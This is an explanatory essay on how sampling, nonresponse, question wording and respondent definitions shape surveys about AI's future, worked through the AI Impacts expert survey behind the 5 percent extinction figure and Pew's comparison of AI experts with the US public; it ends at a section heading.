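# How respondent definitions, sampling and question wording shape surveys about the future of AI

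## How a survey figure is made, and how it can mislead

A survey is a way to estimate what a large group of people thinks or does by questioning some of its members. Surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) cover different groups. AI researchers estimate when machines will match human workers and how likely things are to go very badly. Members of the public report whether AI worries them, and managers report whether their firms use it. A survey's headline figure is the number that news reports, summaries and policy documents repeat. Some headline figures have spread well beyond the original survey, including the 5 percent chance of human extinction from a survey of AI researchers.

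*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of AI opinion surveys from 2014 to 2023 and found that more than half dated from 2022 or 2023. Researchers have not yet settled on common questions, so a reader can seldom check one survey against another that asked the same question of the same kind of people. The main thing left to check is how each figure was made.

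### From a group of people to a number

Suppose a research team wants to know how many of a country's software engineers expect AI to do most of their work within ten years. The country's software engineers are the target population, the group the survey claims to describe. The team also needs a respondent definition, a rule for who counts as a member, and chooses "anyone who earned money by writing code in the past year". This rule includes a biologist who sold one small script and excludes an engineer who now manages other engineers instead of coding, so the figure will describe a slightly different group from the target population.

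The team then chooses a sampling frame, the list from which it invites people. It uses the 50,000-name membership roll of a national engineering association. Engineers who never joined cannot take part, and if they see AI differently from members, the result will have a coverage error that inviting more members cannot fix.

The team draws 5,000 names at random and emails them. By chance, the people drawn differ a little from the full list, which is sampling error. Of the 5,000, 1,000 reply, a response rate of 20 percent. If the engineers who reply hold different opinions from those who don't, the survey also has nonresponse bias.

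The respondents read the statement "AI will do most of my work within ten years" and mark whether they agree. Measurement error arises at this step because people misread questions, shade their answers or make up an opinion on the spot. The polling firm Ipsos regularly includes an invented politician in its polls, and in 2022, as Dreksler and colleagues recount, 12 percent of respondents claimed to know a great deal or a fair amount about this person. A "don't know" option lets people avoid inventing an answer, but only 11 percent of the questions in the database had one.

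Before publishing, the team weights the answers, counting some more than others so that the sample matches known facts about the population. Engineers under 35 make up half of the association but only a quarter of the replies, so each young respondent counts double and each older one counts as two thirds. This corrects the age mix but assumes that the young engineers who replied think like those who did not. In this invented case, young and old respondents answer alike, so the result stays at 60 percent.

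The press release reads "Six in ten engineers expect AI to take their jobs". It drops the ten-year limit, changes "most of my work" to "their jobs", and omits that four fifths of the invited engineers never replied. Real summaries also leave out information. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of an official survey of British adults in which 28 percent saw more risks than benefits in AI and 14 percent saw more benefits than risks. Pessimists did outnumber optimists two to one, but a reader given only those two numbers would not know that the largest group, at 43 percent, thought the risks and benefits were equal.

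### Random samples, volunteers and the margin of error

The engineers' survey used a probability sample, which Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, define as one that gives every member of the population a known chance of selection greater than zero. Here each name on the roll had one chance in ten. A probability panel is a standing group of respondents recruited by random selection, for example from postal addresses, and surveyed repeatedly. Members of an opt-in panel signed up themselves, usually for payment, and nobody knows how likely any given person was to join. Companies known as panel vendors supply respondents from opt-in panels.

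Opt-in samples are cheap, and most research on attitudes to AI uses them. Of 112 studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18 percent used probability samples, 39 percent used online samples with some effort to match the population, and 43 percent used online samples with no adjustment. According to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024), opt-in surveys may have errors twice as large, on average, as surveys with probability samples. Opt-in surveys also include people who give bogus answers, and Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found no simple solution to this problem.

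Random selection makes it possible to calculate how far chance alone could throw a result off. This is the margin of sampling error, and at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with n respondents, it is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n) = 0.98 / √n

The 0.25 is 0.5 times 0.5, the value for a yes-or-no question on which opinion splits evenly, which gives the largest margin. The 1.96 makes the margin wide enough that, if the team repeated its random draw many times and put the margin around each result, about 95 in 100 of those ranges would contain the true value. For 1,000 engineers the margin is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points, and halving it would take four times as many respondents. For the 250 young engineers alone the margin is 6.2 points, so findings about subgroups deserve more caution than findings about the whole sample.

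Two adjustments widen this margin. The first is for weighting and survey design. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a New York Times/Siena College poll of 1,532 voters. The simple formula gives a margin of 2.5 points, but the pollsters' own figure, which allowed for weighting and design, was 2.8. *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023), an explainer from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), notes that such effects can be substantial. The second adjustment applies when a report compares two answers to the same question, such as the shares of optimists and pessimists. The margin on the gap between them is roughly double the margin on either share.

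The formula for the margin of error assumes a random draw, so it doesn't apply to a sample of volunteers. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026), presented at AAPOR's conference, quotes AAPOR's position that reporting a margin of error for an opt-in sample is "misleading".

Even for a good random sample, the margin of error covers only chance variation in who is selected, not errors from coverage, nonresponse or measurement. Elections are the one case where pollsters can regularly check their estimates against the actual result. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* (Morris) compared 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the results and found that about 23 percent missed by more than their theoretical margin, where chance alone would produce 5 percent. *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations* (Kennedy, 2024) cites 55 percent for polls in 2020, but that count set the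 error in the lead between two candidates against the reported margin, which normally applies to one candidate's share.

Several researchers have proposed doubling the reported margin of error. That seems a reasonable start for AI surveys too, but they differ from election polls. Election pollsters must also guess who will turn out to vote. But "who will you vote for?" is a much clearer question than most questions about AI, and pollsters can learn from decades of election results.

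### The people who did not answer

Nonresponse is the error that a reader can most easily put into numbers. Groves and Couper give the formula:

bias = share who did not respond × (average among respondents − average among nonrespondents)

In the engineers' survey, 20 percent responded and 60 percent of them agreed with the statement. Suppose that only 40 percent of the other engineers would have agreed. The bias is then 0.80 × (60 − 40) = 16 points, and the true figure is 60 − 16 = 44 percent, a minority rather than a majority. The bias is about five times the margin of error of 3.1 points. A bigger survey would not reduce it. If the team had emailed all 50,000 members and received 10,000 replies, the margin of error would have shrunk to about 1 point, but the bias would still have been 16.

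A low response rate does not prove a large bias, however, because bias also depends on how much respondents and nonrespondents differ. Groves and Couper illustrate this with invented figures for spending on clothes, where respondents average $201. With a 60 percent response rate and nonrespondents who average $228, the bias is $10.80. With a 95 percent response rate and nonrespondents who average $501, it is $15, so the survey with the higher response rate has the larger bias. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, likewise report that surveys with more nonresponse do not consistently have more bias. But when the response rate is low, a given difference between the two groups produces more bias and is harder to rule out. The *Nonresponse Bias Analysis* standard of NCES, the US agency for education statistics, requires a check for bias whenever fewer than 85 percent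 respond.

Weighting by age can correct for young engineers replying less often than older ones, but not for differences in who replies within an age group. Those differences are more worrying in surveys about AI, because people who already think a lot about AI may be more likely to open an email about it, and they would then be overrepresented among both young and old respondents.

How bad could it be if one assumes nothing whatever about the people who stayed silent? Dominitz and Manski set out the worst-case bounds. At the low end, no nonrespondent agrees:

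lowest possible value = response rate × share of respondents who agree = 0.20 × 60 = 12 percent

At the high end, every nonrespondent agrees, which adds the whole 80 percent who did not respond:

highest possible value = 12 + 80 = 92 percent

So the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 92 percent, a range as wide as the share of people who did not respond. In the New York Times/Siena poll, about 1.4 percent of the voters the pollsters tried to reach took part. The same approach changes that poll's result from 54.4 percent for Donald Trump, plus or minus 2.5 points, to 50.1 percent, plus or minus 49.3 points.

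The engineers who did not reply are unlikely to all think alike, and election polls do not in practice miss by 49 points. The bounds are still useful because they show how much a headline figure depends on assumptions about nonrespondents. They narrow quickly if we assume a limit on how far nonrespondents differ from respondents. If the difference is at most 10 points, between 52 and 68 percent of engineers agree. If it could be 20 points, the range is 44 to 76 percent. Most engineers agree only if more than 47.5 percent of those who did not reply would have agreed. An election pollster can defend such an assumption with past results. There are none for a question about AI in ten years' time, so researchers need other evidence, such as a follow-up study of people who ignored the first invitation.

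### What the question does to the answer

A wording effect is a change in answers that comes from how researchers put a question or its answer options. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* has measured examples of most of the main kinds, none of them about AI:

- Labels shift answers when two names for the same thing carry different feelings: 51 percent favoured letting doctors give dying patients "the means to end their lives", but 44 percent favoured letting doctors help them commit suicide.
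- Answer options steer people towards whatever is on the list, so that 58 percent of voters in 2008 picked the economy as their main issue when the list included it and 35 percent named it unprompted.
- One-sided introductions put a consideration for one side into people's minds just before they answer, as when support for invading Iraq fell from 68 to 43 percent once the question mentioned thousands of American casualties.
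- Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it is, and it inflates measured belief in conspiracy theories, according to *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*.
- Examples can anchor an answer, meaning that a number or case in the question pulls replies towards itself, as might happen if a question about the odds of disaster offered "say, 10 percent" as an illustration.

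Earlier questions in a survey can also affect how people answer later ones. In December 2008, 88 percent of Americans surveyed were dissatisfied with the state of the country when asked right after a question about President Bush, compared with 78 percent when that question was left out.

The standard way to test for a wording effect is to write two versions of a question and give each to a random half of the sample. Any gap too large for chance must then come from the wording. Most headline figures come from a single version, so the size of the effect is unknown until somebody changes the question. When the US Census Bureau did this, the new wording nearly doubled the measured share of businesses using AI. The engineers' survey used an agree-or-disagree statement, so agreement bias may have raised its 60 percent figure, though probably not by much, since Pew finds the bias weaker among educated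 and well-informed people.

### Describing a group and being right about the future

Suppose every engineer in the country answered a perfectly neutral question about whether AI will do most of their work within ten years, and 44 percent agreed that it will. The survey would correctly describe what engineers think, but whether AI will do most of their work would remain as open as before. Better sampling makes a survey more representative, meaning that its figure more closely matches what the group thinks. The accuracy of the group's forecast is how closely it matches what happens, which depends on how much the group knows.

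Surveying experts offers only limited protection against error. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict AI progress on two hard tests, including a set of mathematics problems called MATH. The contestants were professional superforecasters, who have a record of unusually good predictions. They underestimated progress, and AI experts underestimated it even more, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) places the actual results in the far tail of what both groups had thought possible. In mid-2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, AI researchers surveyed about future progress put tasks such as writing a high school history essay years away. Better sampling would not have fixed these errors, because the researchers' real opinion was wrong.

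These forecasts, most of them short-term, underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would advance. This does not show that the same people underestimated the risk of extinction, because that risk depends on much besides the speed of progress, and nobody can check an extinction forecast in time to learn from it.

How much it matters that respondents are representative, or that they are good forecasters, depends on how the figure will be used. A legislator who wants to know whether voters would support a law on AI needs a representative figure, whether or not the voters are good forecasters. Someone planning for AI's arrival in a profession needs accurate forecasts, and may do better with a dozen people who have a good record on similar questions than with a perfectly representative sample of the profession, as long as nobody reports the dozen's view as the profession's.

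## The survey of AI authors behind the 5 percent extinction figure

In January 2024 news outlets reported that AI researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure comes from the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts first ran in 2016 and repeated in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, the group's lead researcher, has led every round. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal article from October 2025.

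The 2024 results were still unpublished at the start of 2026. At the end of October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics, that they were "coming soon." That reply was still the latest post on the AI Impacts blog in January 2026, so the 2023 round was the newest one outsiders could examine.

### Who received the survey

The target population was AI researchers, defined in 2023 as anyone who had published in 2022 at one of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, which served as the sampling frame. After 1,607 addresses turned out not to work, 18,459 people remained, of whom 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15 percent. The 2022 round, which covered only NeurIPS and ICML, had 738 respondents and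 a response rate of 17 percent.

This definition counts a doctoral student with one co-authored paper and leaves out an engineer who builds AI systems at a company but never publishes. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in the preprint of the same article that the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list of venues omits FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Going from two venues to six hardly changed the results, and forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task differed by about three months between authors from the old and new venues. But all six venues publish mainly technical work, so this comparison can't show how authors at the ethics conferences would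 have answered.

To encourage replies, the team first offered $50 to a random group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another group of the same size. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of 16 minutes. The team also sent an advance notice and at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people would not decide whether to take part based on their views about risk. However, it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, which recipients could have looked up.

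Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the project.

### Two descriptions of nearly the same event

One random group of respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when full automation of labor (FAOL) would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider only feasibility, not whether anyone would adopt the machines. Since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, the two events should happen at about the same time.

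The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50 percent chance by 2047 and full automation of labor (FAOL) a 50 percent chance by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years. These gaps are much larger than the change that drew attention in 2023, when the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but the two questions differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. According to the preprint, people may also have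 pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have overlooked the instruction to ignore adoption.

Respondents' forecasts also conflict with each other. They expected HLMI to arrive before machines could match surgeons and AI researchers, although HLMI by definition includes every task that surgeons and AI researchers do.

A second experiment varied the form of the question. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent and asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half were given fixed periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and asked how likely HLMI was within each. The fixed-years group put the 50 percent point 34 years away, and the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away. In the raw answers, reported in Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*,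 the median respondent asked for years gave HLMI a 50 percent chance within 20 years, while the median respondent asked for probabilities gave it 30 percent over the same period.

Nobody knows which form of the question comes closer to what researchers believe, and many may have had no settled belief. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander suggests that many of them work on narrow problems such as computer vision, had never considered the question in these terms, and made up an answer on the spot. Small changes in wording affect such opinions most.

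The published date of 2047 also depends on how the team combined the answers. Each respondent's three answers become a smooth curve that gives, for every year t, the probability that HLMI is feasible by then. The team then averages the curves:

average probability by year t = (sum of all respondents' probabilities by year t) / (number of respondents)

The headline year is the one in which this average reaches 50 percent, but a typical researcher may not think the odds are even in that year. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of answers near 0 percent and another near 100 percent, with few answers near the average.

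Adamczewski pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight and takes the median curve instead of the mean. His combined forecast gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, but he argues for a single pooled figure because readers otherwise pick the date they like. He checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Of the seven that gave a date for human-level AI, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. A reader who knows the survey through later papers has therefore probably seen the HLMI date of 2047 but not the FAOL date of 2116.

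### Four questions that mention extinction

Almost every respondent answered two questions that mentioned human extinction. The first asked them to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100 percent among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The second asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It came in three versions, assigned at random. Version A named "future AI advances" as the cause, and version B named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Version C added "within the next 100 years" to version A. The medians and means below are from AI Impacts' results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the last column is from the journal article.

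| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10 percent or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad impact, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| A: future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| B: human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| C: future AI advances, next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The headline "5 percent chance of extinction" is a simplification, because all four questions cover more than extinction. Grace lists this among the survey's limitations. Some respondents wrote in other risks, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability they gave.

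The median for version B is twice that for version A, even though the outcome in B cannot be more likely, because losing control of AI is one of the ways in which AI advances could cause disaster. A commenter under AI Impacts' announcement of the results on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the answers were "nonsensical". Much of the difference arises because respondents tend to choose round numbers, writing 5 or 10 and seldom 7, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 once half of them answer 10 or more. In version A 47 percent did so, and in version B 51 percent. The margin of sampling error on a gap between groups of these sizes is about 4.7 points, so chance alone could account for the jump. The means are further apart, however, and naming a specific cause may also have made disaster easier to imagine.

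Round numbers also hide change, because the median can stay the same while the rest of the distribution shifts. The median on the "extremely bad" question was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but between 2022 and 2023 the share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent.

It is unclear how literally to take the 5 percent figure. One forum commenter guessed that many people write 5 percent to mean "small chance, don't know", and in another study people who answered in "1 in X" odds gave far lower figures. AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that many respondents gave 10 percent or more, which is hard to read as meaning "almost never".

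### Critics of the questions and the funding

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who fear existential risk, and that some asked respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. The "extremely bad" question does make that assumption, but versions A, B and C do not, and their medians are no lower, so the assumption doesn't seem to explain the 5 percent.

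His broader complaint is harder to answer because all four questions mention human extinction. Comparing them cannot show how the mention affects people who would not have thought of extinction themselves. A test would need a version that asks about very bad outcomes without giving extinction as an example.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it because the questions did not say how AI would cause extinction. Version B gives a general mechanism, loss of control, and respondents gave it a higher probability. A more detailed scenario might have lowered the figure, but the survey has not included one.

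Some critics also distrust the survey's funding because Open Philanthropy and other past funders of AI Impacts support effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace replies that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any one funder. Much of the money went to respondents, and she thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to please the funder.

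That reply deals with pressure from funders, but people who already share a funder's interests need no pressure to ask about extinction. The survey's openness is a better defence. The team has published its questions and anonymised data, registered its analysis plan in advance, and kept most of the wording the same since 2016. Anyone can also see respondents' other answers. For example, 86 percent thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, though the January headlines repeated the 5 percent.

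### How different would the silent 85 percent have to be?

Nonresponse has drawn the longest debate. In a comment on the AI Impacts forum post, a user named lilly argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may have ignored the email, so the 15 percent who replied can't represent the field. The commenter added that leading medical journals want response rates above 60 percent. Grace and her co-authors point to a review of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26 percent and the expected rate for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10 percent. The review shows that 15 percent is normal for a survey of this kind, but it leaves open whether the answers are biased.

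The size of the bias needed to overturn the headline figure is easy to work out. The median researcher gives at least 5 percent as long as half or more of all researchers would give 5 percent or more. On the "extremely bad" question, 57.8 percent of respondents did. If x is the share of nonrespondents who would have done the same, the population sits exactly at the halfway point when:

0.15 × 57.8 + 0.85 × x = 50

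x = (50 − 8.7) / 0.85 = 48.6

The population median would fall below 5 percent if fewer than about 49 percent of nonrespondents would have given 5 percent or more, a share 9 points lower than among respondents. That gap would arise if 17.4 percent of the more worried researchers and 12.7 percent of the less worried ones answered the survey, making the more worried 1.4 times as likely to reply.

A defender of the survey in the same forum thread argued that a threefold difference in response rates would be implausibly large. The biggest differences between types of researcher were about 1.5 to 1, and the defender expected any effect of opinion to be about that size. This is a reasonable guess, but even a difference that size would pull the median below 5 percent. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to reply, the true share giving 5 percent or more would be 48 percent. If they were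 twice as likely, it would be 41 percent, and at three times, 31 percent. The median is therefore much less robust than the broader finding that a large part of the field, at least three in ten even if the difference was threefold, sees a 5 percent or greater chance of an extremely bad outcome.

One of Grace's replies in the AI Impacts FAQ is that few people left midway. Of those who answered any question, 95 percent reached the end, and on average 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. This refutes the claim that sceptics quit when the extinction questions came up, but it does not account for the 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them would have given less than 5 percent, the share giving at least 5 percent would fall to 49 percent of everyone who opened the survey. That assumption is extreme, since they could see only the first three pages without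 answering, and extinction first comes up on the third.

The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women 66 percent as common. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person invited, and people in Asia 84 percent as likely. Most of these traits had little connection with answers about AI, and some of the exceptions ran against the critics. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10 percent on the extinction questions, against 5 percent for Europe and North America, so their lower response rate pulls the figure down. But only 48 percent of respondents with more than twenty years in their field gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5 percent or more. The comparison also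 doesn't measure what nonrespondents think about AI, and traits like these are only a rough guide to opinion.

Her best evidence concerns respondents' motives for taking the survey, which asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, gave the same 5 percent median on the extinction questions as everyone else. People who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to take a survey to promote their views on it. Only 10.3 percent of respondents had thought about it "a great deal". Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, about 53 percent of the other respondents would still have done so.

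This makes it very unlikely that committed worriers produced the result. The opposite kind of selection is harder to rule out, because researchers who find such questions silly or harmful may have thought little about them and may also delete the email. In 2024 the team let people who declined say why. Twelve did, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expect from such research. Grace considers a case in which roughly 10 percent of nonrespondents stay away because of their opinions, though she thinks even that share is unlikely. If all of them would have given an answer below 5 percent, and the other nonrespondents resemble respondents, 53 percent of the field would still give 5 percent or more. If the true share is two in twelve, that figure falls to just under 50 percent, but twelve people are far too few to show which share is closer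 to the truth.

The real share of AI researchers who give at least 5 percent is probably near half, so "the median AI researcher gives at least 5 percent" could be true or slightly false. Reading it as "about half of the AI researchers who publish at these venues" should not mislead a policymaker much. To estimate the share more precisely, the team would need answers from people who ignored the first invitation. Grace suggests paying some of them far more than $50 and comparing their answers, although when she tried $100 in 2022, it seemed, if anything, to lower the response rate.

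### Comparing the forecasts with what happened

Nobody can check the extinction figure, but many respondents also gave dates for concrete tasks, and some of those tasks have now happened.

Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 rounds with events up to 2023. The 2016 respondents did well, with six milestones arriving earlier than their median forecast and six later. The 2022 respondents did badly, with nine milestones arriving earlier than they expected and none later. Part of this imbalance was unavoidable, since their earliest forecast date was 2024 and no milestone could yet be late. But the respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of happening as early as they did. Good forecasters should have had at most about three such surprises among the 32 milestones.

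Some of the milestones had already been reached when respondents forecast them. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five other milestones that respondents had put four to ten years away. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, whatever the current year. In the six years between the two rounds, the typical forecast date moved three years later, about half the shift expected if people had kept giving the same number of years.

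Mathematics offers the most striking comparison. In 2023 respondents judged two mathematical milestones to be the hardest of all 39 tasks. They expected it to take 22 years, until 2045, before AI had an even chance of routinely proving theorems good enough for top journals, including coming up with the theorems. For solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, they expected 27 years, until 2050. (The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each solution.)

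In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof came three years after the survey and 24 years before the forecast date.

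The proof does not exactly match the survey's wording. The milestone required AI to pick a problem from a list and solve it "without more input from humans", and Alpöge guided the approach part of the way. Alpöge recalls in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A strict judge could say the milestone is still open. But the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of deciding to try, and it would now be hard to argue that a solution without a human guide is another 24 years away.

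A forecast of even odds by 2050 leaves some chance of success by 2026, so one early result cannot refute it. But together with the eight surprises from the 2022 round, that result suggests that respondents in the two later rounds tended to expect capabilities too late, though the 2016 respondents had shown no such tendency by 2023. The later HLMI date of 2047 is probably also too late, at least for work done on a computer. It is harder to tell whether it is too late for physical work, which HLMI also includes.

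Later forecasters, who had seen more recent progress, were less far off. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That wording clearly covers what Alpöge and Claude did. Their proof came a year after the paper was published, though the median expert had given a 40 percent chance that nothing of the kind would happen by 2040.

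## Who counts as an AI expert

AI Impacts counted people as AI researchers if they had published at one of six technical venues in a single year. Pew Research Center used a broader rule in 2024, when it compared AI experts in the United States with the public. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of US adults. The 17 percent comes from Pew's probability panel of US adults, which Pew weights to match population statistics. The 56 percent depends on a list that the researchers had to build themselves, because there is no existing list or census of AI experts.

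### How Pew built its list

Pew Research Center's team chose 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024, with advice from three outside specialists. Some were research meetings such as NeurIPS and AAAI, along with the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, whose absence from the AI authors' survey Margaret Mitchell had criticised. Others were trade events such as Ai4, AI and Big Data Expo North America, and the AI in Finance Summit New York. Brian Kennedy, a co-author of the report, explains in Pew's *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence* that the team wanted expertise in business, ethics and social effects as well as in machine learning. The team also included the affinity groups that meet alongside NeurIPS, to reach women and Black and Hispanic researchers.

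The researchers then listed everyone who had presented at or published in each conference. For research conferences they used the proceedings, which name every co-author, and for events without proceedings they used the public list of speakers. A paper with eight American authors could therefore add eight experts, while a company talk would usually add one. This probably helps explain why 66 percent of respondents worked at a college or university and only 21 percent at a private company. Forty percent were students. McClain and colleagues don't report how many names came from each conference, so readers can't tell how much the 56 percent reflects NeurIPS alone.

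After removing people living outside the United States, the team had 8,377 names and found email addresses for 7,933 of them. The first 600 invitations, sent in mid-August, produced very few completed surveys. The team waited for the academic year to start and rewrote the invitation to emphasize the topic more, whereas AI Impacts had kept its description vague.

The team also tested payment by inviting 400 people and offering a random half of them a $25 gift card. The results led the team to offer $25 to everyone in the main survey, so the gift card probably increased replies. The report does not give the number of replies in each half, so readers can't tell how large the effect was. They also can't tell whether paid respondents held different views from unpaid ones.

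In the end 1,013 people completed the survey. Another 41 refused or stopped partway, 6,850 never logged on, and 444 had no known address. (A further 29 turned out not to live in the US or not to work on AI.) The response rate is:

1,013 / (1,013 + 41 + 6,850 + 444) = 12 percent

As in the AI authors' survey, few people left Pew's survey partway, so any nonresponse bias would come mainly from those who ignored the email. Mitchell, who ignored her invitation to the AI authors' survey, told Scientific American that junior people and people "keen to have their voices heard" are more likely to reply. Students made up 40 percent of Pew's respondents, which would fit her guess, but the invitation list may simply have included many students.

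### What the 3.1-point margin leaves out

McClain and colleagues report a margin of sampling error of 3.1 points for the experts, which is what the usual formula gives for 1,013 people drawn at random. But the team emailed everyone whose address it had rather than drawing a sample. If everyone had replied, the results would have described the people invited with no sampling error. They caution that the answers represent only the experts who responded, and for those 1,013 people the 56 percent is exact. The margin makes sense only if the people who replied resemble a random sample of the list, and with a 12 percent response rate that is the main thing in doubt. Weighting can't settle whether they do because nobody knows the mix of ages, sexes and employers in the true population, which is why Pew left the expert answers unweighted.

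It is more useful to ask, as with the AI authors, how different the silent 88 percent would have to be. If x is the share of them who expect a positive effect, experts as a whole are evenly split when:

0.12 × 56 + 0.88 × x = 50

x = (50 − 6.7) / 0.88 = 49

If the experts who didn't reply were 7 points less optimistic than those who did, optimists would no longer be a majority. For the experts' overall share to fall to the public's 17 percent, only about 12 percent of those who didn't reply could be optimistic, which would make them less optimistic than the public. The survey therefore gives weak support for the claim that most AI experts are optimistic, but fairly strong support for the claim that experts of the kind on this list are far more optimistic than the public.

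### Which experts are optimistic

The average also combines very different answers from male and female experts. Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected a positive effect on the country. The gap was much smaller in the general public, at 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women. The choice of conferences and the pattern of replies affected the headline figure because 74 percent of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women and the same answers within each group, the figure would have been about 50 percent instead of 56.

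Experts' answers to this question differed less by employer. A positive effect was expected by 63 percent of those at private companies and 55 percent of those at universities. The gap was wider on whether US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence that they would, compared with 39 percent of experts at companies.

The gap between experts and the public also depends on the subject. Seventy-three percent of experts expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 percent of the public, but only 11 percent of experts and 9 percent of the public expected a good effect on elections. Twenty percent of experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years, compared with 35 percent of the public.

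News reports can lose the details of how Pew defined its experts. The Seattle broadcaster KIRO 7 described them as "nearly 100" people who work with, research or produce popular AI models. The real number was ten times that, and someone who spoke at a finance summit or wrote a paper on fairness need not have worked on any popular model. Pew itself has used "expert" more loosely. In Pew Research Center's *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (2021), the experts were 602 people who responded to emailed invitations to a canvass.

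### Five groups on the chance of catastrophe

Estimates of the chance that AI ends in extinction or something similar vary far more between groups than Pew's figures do.

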